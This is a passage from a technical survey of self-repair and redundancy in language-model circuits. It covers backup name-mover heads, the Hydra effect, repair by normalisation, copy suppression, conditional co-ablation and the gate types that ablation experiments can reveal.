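Calling two circuits "the same" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five kinds of correspondence:

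- **Functional:** components in both models pass the same test of what they do.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at the same point in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures among the weights or activations.

Models can develop the same type of attention head at a similar point in training but in different positions. In 36 Pythia runs, nine at each of four sizes, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size, while their positions varied much more.

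The five induction heads in the six-model comparison meet only part of the functional standard, because the study selected them by attention alone. Their positions also differ between models, with all five near the middle of the network in GPT-2 large but four of the five in the first quarter in Pythia 2.8B. Position may not matter much for ablation, but the relations between components do, because a backup can respond only if it receives some signal of the damage. It is therefore safer to say that these models share a kind of head than that they share a circuit.

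In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a stricter standard that doesn't require describing the algorithm first. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. The models score 0 if each model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which makes the models indistinguishable.

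On the IOI task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families had average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, respectively, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. It is also a reason to compare ablations within a family before comparing across families, although IOI scores don't carry over to copying random tokens.

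A high score doesn't guarantee the same response to damage. For example, the distance between the OR and AND networks is zero under any measure calculated from undamaged activity. Similarly, if researchers leave a dormant backup out of the circuit, Sun and Toneva's procedure can alter the backup when making variants and still treat them as the same implementation.

Matching circuits without considering how the models respond to ablation is partly useful for studying redundancy. If two models had to respond the same way to every ablation to count as having the same circuit, researchers could not test whether models with the same circuit respond differently. They therefore have to match circuits by how the intact models work, leaving out the response they are studying.

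### A matched comparison

No published study seems to match language models on both behaviour and wiring and then compare their sensitivity to ablation. The pairs trained with and without layer dropout had nearly equal losses, but that experiment didn't compare their circuits. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) comes closer for induction heads. It compares models trained with equal compute under different regimes, and ablates the top 2% of induction heads in each layer as well as random heads. But models trained with equal compute can still differ in behaviour and wiring.

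A fully matched study would need several steps, in this order:

1. Train one architecture on the same data from many seeds, so that every model has the same number of heads.
2. Keep the models that perform equally well on the task, judged by the logit difference on each prompt as well as by average accuracy.
3. Match heads by what they attend to, what they write and which heads feed them, using only measurements that don't reveal the response to ablation.
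4. Fix the matches, then ablate the corresponding heads one at a time and in growing groups, with the same replacement method and many random controls.
5. Check whether the models differ by more than the same model does when the prompts change.

Most of the models for such a study already exist. The nine public runs of Pythia 410M, with 384 heads each, may suit a copying task better than the 160M runs, because Pythia 160M copies poorly. Bali and colleagues have also released the weights from all their runs. Researchers could use their Adam and AdamW models to test whether weight decay changes tolerance to ablation as well as stability. The smaller ones trained on only 2 billion tokens, about when previous-token heads emerge in Pythia, so researchers would first have to check that these models can copy at all.

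## Single ablations in language models and the discovery of self-repair

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) zeroed attention heads in a translation model one at a time and measured translation quality. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. The paper concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. But a small effect from removing one head could mean that the head does nothing, that it makes one of many small contributions that add up, or that other heads replace it. Researchers began to separate these cases in 2022, when they noticed that ablating one component can change how others behave.

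### The backup name-movers

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking their IOI circuit for missing parts. Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so they suspected there were more name-movers than the three they knew. They mean-ablated all three together, and to their surprise, the average logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

They then repeated path patching, the test that had first identified the name-movers. It changes a head's output only along its direct route to the final scores and freezes the other attention heads. With the name-movers removed, heads that had contributed only slightly became the main contributors. The two negative name-movers also pushed the scores away from "Mary" less than before, and one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), began to push them toward "Mary".

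Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups because they had no other role in the circuit and their direct effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, an arbitrary cut-off. This criterion measures how much a head contributes after the ablation, not how much its contribution has grown. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 met it even though the ablation can't change their outputs, because they share a layer with two of the name-movers and come before the third. Any growth in their measured effect must therefore come from the MLP layers or normalisation after them.

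Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and from the model, the model performed much better. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of this test. A search for the removals that would produce the largest gap between circuit and model found sets of heads that left a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

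Single ablation would also have missed the backup heads. Gong and colleagues report that these eight heads rank near the bottom of all heads in GPT-2 small by single-ablation effect, but near the top once the name-mover heads are removed.

### The Hydra effect

The IOI result came from one narrow task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it recalled facts. Google DeepMind trained this 32-layer model without any form of dropout. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

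For every attention layer and every MLP layer, they measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred next token:

- **Direct effect.** They passed the layer's output straight through the final matrix, with the normalisation factor fixed, to see how much it added to the score.
- **Total effect.** They replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts in turn, let all later layers respond, and averaged the change in the score.

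McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because removing it takes away its contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. Some disagreement is normal, since early layers work mainly through later ones and have almost no direct effect. That can't explain why removing a layer often had a smaller total effect than the layer's direct contribution.

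To find the cause, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model, they often lower the score of the leading token, but they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the token is ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure.

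Across all the prompts, the combined response was roughly proportional to what the ablated attention layer had contributed. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was greatest after ablations in the middle layers, when later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Other attention layers supplied more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers reducing their erasure rather than from other attention layers taking over.

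Rushing and Nanda show why this matters with an example. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the first component and the second stops subtracting, the score falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 70% of the damage, although no other component has taken over the first one's role.

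### Individual heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers, which is a drastic change, and had used only factual prompts. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most of the Pythia and GPT-2 models they used a million tokens. They defined the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

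If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A typical head contributes much to the answer on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across model sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable loss.

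These averages hide large differences between tokens. In Pythia 410M, the rest of the model barely compensated for a removed head on some tokens, and on others it compensated so much that removing the head improved the prediction. For one head with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that the model always restores 70% of the loss.

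The measure also covers only a head's direct effect. A head that works entirely through other heads has no direct effect to restore, so Rushing and Nanda's results don't show whether models compensate for its loss.

In Pythia 1B, self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer. This was especially puzzling because the model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP could compensate for the ablation. Only the final normalisation comes after those heads.

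### Repair by normalisation

Normalisation rescales whatever remains after an ablation, and how much it restores depends on what the head wrote. A stream of just two numbers is enough to show this. Let the first number support the right answer and the second carry everything else, and let

score = 20 × first number ÷ length of the stream.

If the stream is (6, 8), its length is 10 and the score is 12. The table compares three possible heads. Each contributes 1 of the 6, so each has a direct effect of 2, but they contribute different amounts to the 8.

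| What the head wrote | Stream without it | Length | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.33) | (5, 6.67) | 8.33 | 12.0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (5, 8) | 9.43 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| (1, −1) | (5, 9) | 10.30 | 9.7 | 2.3 |

The first head's output points in the same direction as the whole stream. Removing it shortens the stream without changing its direction, and normalisation fully compensates for the loss. The third head cancels part of the rest of the stream, so removing it lengthens the stream, and the score falls by more than the head contributed.

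Rushing and Nanda argue that real heads tend to resemble the first two cases, because components that support the same prediction often write in similar directions. They checked this for one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

In a real model, a single head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so ablating it changes the normalisation factor by only a few per cent. A ratio of 1.02 between the old and new factors would add 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average IOI gap of 3.56, so normalisation probably explains little of that model's backup behaviour.

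Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They expressed the repair on each token as a percentage of the head's direct effect, then raised negative values to 0 and lowered values above 100 to 100. This clipping matters because the raw percentages vary widely. For example, values of −50%, 20% and 400% average 123%, but 40% after clipping. Rushing and Nanda describe the estimate as directional rather than precise. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a model restored 60% of a head's direct effect in total, normalisation's 30% would be half of the self-repair.

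Two later studies found a smaller role for normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attributed to it at most 4.5% of the response they checked in models judging statements true or false. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve the name in IOI. Normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits restored. Part of the difference may arise because both studies measured the gap between competing answers instead of the right answer's score alone. Rescaling changes a small gap less than a large logit.

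Researchers can exclude this kind of repair by freezing the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation. Avoiding zero ablation also helps, because zero ablation changes the length of the stream most.

### Neurons and heads that stop opposing the answer

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLP layers for the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia 160M and identified the neuron that restored most of the loss on each token. This neuron had usually lowered the right answer's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, which they call anti-erasure.

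A few neurons can have a large effect on self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most restored at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect for more than 40% of the tokens tested. Different neurons contributed on different prompts, and in Pythia 160M no neuron was among the ten largest contributors for more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda don't say what overall share of self-repair comes from anti-erasure, because slight changes in the experimental setup could have altered the figure. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change a little, and that these gains and losses largely cancel out. The repair from the most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total.

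Attention heads can oppose an answer in the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, the negative name-mover that changed sign in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They found that it does a similar job on ordinary web text:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
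2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by disabling everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. The restricted head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

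In IOI, the name-movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its score. When the name-movers are ablated, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads' direct contributions after this ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

The backup heads contribute to the repair differently. The name-movers' output makes negative heads attend more to "Mary" and backup heads attend less. Removing the name-movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy the name more. The two groups also seem to use different signals. When McDougall and colleagues edited the name-movers' output to remove the direction that raises the score of "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before. They must be responding to something else in that output,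 which the researchers couldn't identify.

The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the residual stream still predicts the repeated word at layer 11, so head 11.10 suppresses that prediction more strongly.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues separated these mechanisms by dividing the loss after an ablation into parts:

fall in logit difference = lost direct contribution − released suppression − response of other components − effect of normalisation.

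Released suppression is the amount by which copy-suppressing heads reduce their suppression. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, it accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 logits restored, and all the other heads and MLP layers together accounted for 0.51.

They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. All six chose the right name on at least 99% of IOI prompts, with average logit differences between 3.95 and 5.05. Removing the same number of heads would have damaged each model by a different amount, so they removed heads from each until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. They also repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their original outputs, and again with the copy-suppressing heads frozen as well. In the table, a negative fall means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation.

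| Model | Lost direct contribution | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

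The three smaller models recovered completely, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what the removed heads had contributed. One reason is that the larger models have less copy suppression to release. In the undamaged 410M model, copy suppression lowers the logit difference by an amount equal to about 25% of its final value, compared with 5% in the 12B model.

Freezing the backup heads made the damage worse at every model size, so the larger models still have backups. In the 12B model, freezing them increased the damage by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a response spread over more heads may include changes that cancel each other. It took 34 heads to supply 90% of the helpful response in the 12B model, compared with one head in the 1B model.

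These models come close to the opening puzzle. They perform about equally well, earlier analyses found a similar IOI circuit across the Pythia family, and the researchers matched the damage, yet the loss ranged from nothing to more than half. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size and the researchers tested one training run of each. The trend is the opposite of the one in GPT-2's random-token copying results, where the two larger models lost less. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the GPT-2 experiment removed a fixed number of heads instead of matching the contribution lost.

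### Proposed reasons for self-repair

In normal use, a language model never loses a head or a layer, so it isn't obvious why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, but McGrath and colleagues' model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so it can't be the general explanation. Dropout may still contribute, since *Scheduled DropHead* found that training a translation model with randomly missing heads made it more robust to later pruning of heads.

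McGrath and colleagues proposed a related idea, natural dropout, in which training updates occasionally break a component and a network benefits from having others that can compensate. They present this as conjecture and have no direct evidence for it.

A better-supported explanation is that self-repair is a by-product of components that are useful in the undamaged model. McDougall and colleagues sampled the web-text predictions that head 10.7 improved most and found that 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. The head also makes GPT-2 small less overconfident. Removing its direct effect changed the model's overall confidence from slightly too high to slightly too low. This benefit does not show why the head formed. It may have developed to correct naive copying by earlier layers, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect.

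Gupta and colleagues found signs of such a correction in the four smaller Pythia models. In those models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. The two largest models showed no overshoot and had little suppression. During training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, but nobody has altered one to see whether the other changes too.

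Layers also correct each other more generally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two outputs (0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite). The reversal grew stronger when the researchers strengthened the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer should also remove part of the reversal. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, where researchers first found self-repair, so it can't be the only cause of self-repair.

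Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can do a job such as copying a name, and the first to do it also produces a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

Some evidence fits this hypothesis. The backup name-movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, without ablation. They also start copying names in IOI when researchers give them the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive. In GPT-2 medium, one head contributes less when researchers add its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. Multi-step circuits are also hard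 to reconcile with the hypothesis, because later layers can't easily repeat the whole sequence of steps.

Self-repair may partly be an artefact of ablation, which can put a model into internal states that no input produces. Repair by normalisation looks like such an artefact. But *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random changes of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed as well as on the size of the change. This is evidence against a purely mechanical reaction to disturbance.

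Self-repair also occurs when heads are degraded but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia 410M to four bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is opposition to the signal that was already present before any damage and weakens when the signal does.

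### What a single ablation can establish

If removing one component destroys a behaviour, the model depends on that component, at least for the prompts and type of ablation tested. But the component may only supply a constant value that later layers need, rather than compute the answer.

A component may still matter even if ablating it has a small effect. Large effects in opposite directions can average to near zero, since self-repair falls short on some prompts and overcompensates on others.

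Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less damaging for circuit discovery than it seems, because researchers only need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. For example, if a head contributes 2 logits and the model restores 70%, the measured effect is 0.6, well above a cut-off of 0.1. With the same repair, a head that contributes 0.3 would have a measured effect of 0.09 and be left out of the circuit. Repair can also be complete on narrow tasks, in which case ablation would miss even the most important head.

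Also measuring the direct effect catches some of these cases, but misses a backup that contributes little until another component is removed. Wang and colleagues found the backup name-movers only because they removed all three name-movers at once.

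## Removing several components at once to expose redundancy

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) turns Wang and colleagues' discovery into a routine for finding backups. Gong and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name-movers for IOI.
2. Ablate every other component alone in the otherwise intact model, and record how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the logits. These become the new reference point.
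4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate every other component again one at a time, and record how far the logits move from the new reference point.
5. Subtract each component's first effect from its second, and rank the components by this growth.

The subtraction separates backups from components that were important all along. A head with a large but unchanged effect scores zero.

### Eleven heads in the IOI circuit

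GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 2.57 on the prompts that Gong and colleagues used. Zeroing the three name-movers lowered it only to 2.29. It fell much further when they also zeroed the eight backups.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of the single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

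Within each group, the losses from removing heads individually add up to roughly the loss from removing them together. The redundancy is between the two groups. Removing both gives a loss of 1.30, while removing each alone gives 0.28 and 0.30, so the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. For random sets of eleven heads, the losses were approximately additive.

Removing all eleven heads leaves nearly half of the logit difference, and the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts. Other components still support the answer, so the eleven heads don't form a complete redundant set.

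The backups also provide only part of the repair. After the name-movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. These include the two negative name-movers, which stop lowering the logit for "Mary" when the name-movers are gone.

### Ranking the backups

Gong and colleagues scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They excluded the name-movers, which left eight backups among 141 heads.

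| What the score measures | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop estimate in the intact model, the best score of its kind | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablation effects (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the GradDrop estimate | 0.938 |
| Second ablation effect divided by the first | 0.984 |
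| Change in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |
| How closely the head's activity tracks the name-movers', with no ablation | 0.93 |

Comparing the model before and after the removal matters more than exactly how each effect is measured. CoAx isn't the most accurate score in the table, but its growth can be interpreted exactly as a sum of interactions, and it avoids dividing by effects close to zero. When mean ablation replaced zeroing, CoAx rose to 0.974 and single ablation to 0.753, so CoAx's advantage over single ablation doesn't depend on zeroing.

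Even with a score of 0.941, the list has many errors near the top. On average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a known backup. The top eight heads include only four of the known backups, and the top 20 include six.

The last row suggests that researchers could find these backups without removing anything, but part of that success comes from the backups' depth, since all eight are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the activity score fell to 0.78, while CoAx fell to 0.91.

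The labels could favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, then separated the three largest contributors from those that contributed little. This recovered the same three name-movers and identified five dormant heads, three of which were already known backups. On the new labels, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

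### Ruling out a general response to damage

Any sufficiently disruptive ablation might make late heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that resembled the name-movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they moved the logits. With the 16 closest matches as primary sets, CoAx's ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are ablated as well as the size of the disturbance.

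Normalisation could also have inflated the remaining heads' effects. To test this, the researchers reused the intact model's normalisation factors during the ablations. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. ROC-AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling had partly hidden the backups rather than creating the pattern.

A head's effect can grow after the removal without the head itself changing. To test for such a change, Gong and colleagues used a freezing test, in which they removed the name-movers and held eight other heads at their original outputs so that those heads couldn't respond.

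| Heads held at their original outputs | Further loss in logit difference | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| CoAx's top eight | 0.90 | 4 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| GradDrop's top eight | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight heads whose activity best tracks the name-movers' | 1.97 | 3 |

The known backups' response produces part of the repair, although heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't contribute to this result because ablating the name-movers doesn't change their outputs. GradDrop's selection contains none of the known backups, so a larger loss doesn't mean that a method has found more of them. Negative name-movers may explain some of the larger losses, because a negative name-mover held at its original output keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength.

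Two further tests gave mixed results. Removing the name-movers affected an incomplete circuit and the model differently, with a gap of 0.47 logits between their responses. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24. Adding eight heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, although just one of them was a known backup.

In the other test, the researchers removed the name-movers together with CoAx's top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name-movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, but the logit difference on each prompt was off by an average of 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads. CoAx did better on the full set of next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

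### Weaker results beyond the known backups

Researchers have documented individual backup heads only for IOI in GPT-2 small. Elsewhere, Gong and colleagues measured each head's repair directly by removing a primary set and then freezing one other head at a time. They used four primary sets (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) and three forms of prompt for each set.

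CoAx's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for name-movers it was only 0.204, and it fell to 0.030 for duplicate-token heads. CoAx can therefore help identify a few strong backups, but its scores are a poor guide to how much repair each head provides.

The researchers also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more that CoAx selected. This damaged copying more than removing ten random heads did in every model, but more than removing the next-strongest induction heads did in only five. Averaged across model families, CoAx's selections did 6.7 times the damage of random ones, compared with 6.9 times for GradDrop's. This is weak evidence about backups in particular, because removing any ten important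 heads would increase the damage.

### Someone has to supply the primary set

Before running CoAx, the analyst must name the primary set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had already done this by tracing the whole circuit. The set doesn't have to be complete. With only one of the three name-movers, ROC-AUC was still 0.94, and with two it was 0.97. But adding one unrelated head to the full set reduced it to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74. An analyst who is unsure about a head may therefore do better to leave it out.

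An incomplete set can still hide redundancy in other circuits. In the earlier network where any one of three components is enough, an analyst who names only one of them will find no backup, because each of the other two can still compensate for the loss of the other.

When CoAx finds backups, an analyst can add them to the primary set and repeat the search, reusing the measurements from the intact model. In IOI, a second round might identify what produces the half of the logit difference that remains after all eleven heads are removed.

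### Removing one connection or two

Chen and colleagues studied redundancy in GPT-2 small using connections instead of heads, so they didn't need a primary set. They first sorted the connections in the IOI circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates by comparing noising with denoising. Then they removed one or two randomly chosen connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They repeated this 30 times for each receiving component.

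The results broadly matched the definitions. In AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little. In ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The single removals are only a weak check, because the researchers had already classified the connections by the effects of noising them individually. Comparing one removal with two is more informative.

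The roles of the connected heads give some independent support. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined heads with different roles, such as when an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The three name-movers fed the output as an ADDER, which agrees with the nearly additive losses that Gong and colleagues measured for them.

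Chen and colleagues tested how much the sorting depends on circuit size by comparing a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, it left out many ADDER connections, and these looked like AND connections. When it was too large, it included ADDER connections that the noising circuit had left out, and these looked like OR connections.

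### Every subset of twelve neurons

Removing a group can show that the group matters, but not how much of it is necessary. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar changes in three smaller models after removing groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

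The questions have two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz also ran the model on the first step alone and copied the 12 neurons' values from that run into the run on the full question. This adds a signal for "Simba" and removes some of the signal for "Scar". An answer flips when the model scores the intermediate answer above the right one.

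| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

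Changing either of two non-overlapping subsets is enough to replace "Scar" with "Simba", as in an OR gate, so the subsets aren't backups for "Scar". These results show that several interventions can change an answer, but not that the right answer survives damage.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer's original lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory, partly because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results.

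Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose removing each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead starts at 2, removing any five neurons flips the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead starts at 4, flipping the answer requires removing nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the starting lead differs.

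The measured effects were close to additive. For the typical question, the sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled by about 0.8, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. The combined effect was therefore somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from additivity by more than the threshold Yavuz set to allow for numerical noise.

The choice of neurons may explain why strong interactions were rare. Six had the largest measured effects when ablated alone, and the other six had the largest gradient estimates among those remaining. Both scores are near zero for members of an OR gate, so this selection tends to exclude redundant components.

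### When "redundancy" means the opposite

When components cover for each other, removing them together does more damage than the total from removing each one alone. Some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov ablated features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separate network had learned to pick out.

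Removing two related features together in Geneformer had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each one alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. Kendiukhov describes this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved. But the ratio is 1 for the ADDER network and 0.5 for the AND network, while the OR network has no finite ratio because removing one component alone causes no loss. Both Geneformer ratios fall between those of the ADDER and AND networks.

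If two features affect the same later computation, removing the second may add little damage once the first is gone. This overlap can reasonably be called redundancy, but not in the sense of a backup that protects the computation, because removing the first feature has already done most of the damage. Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer has no gates that need several of these features at once. The ratios can't support this conclusion, because removing an AND gate's inputs together also does less damage than the total from removing each one separately.

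They don't establish that Geneformer contains AND gates either. The ratio for three features is

|d_ABC| ÷ (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|),

where each d is the change in a later feature, divided by how much that feature varies. Taking absolute values can push the ratio below 1 without any interaction. If one ablation raises a feature by 3 and another lowers it by 1, their combined effect is 2 but the absolute effects sum to 4, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Additive effects can never give a ratio above 1 on this measure.

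Each set of three features came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature may feed a later one. If it does, removing the earlier feature also removes part of the later one's input, so removing both does less damage than the two separate removals added together.

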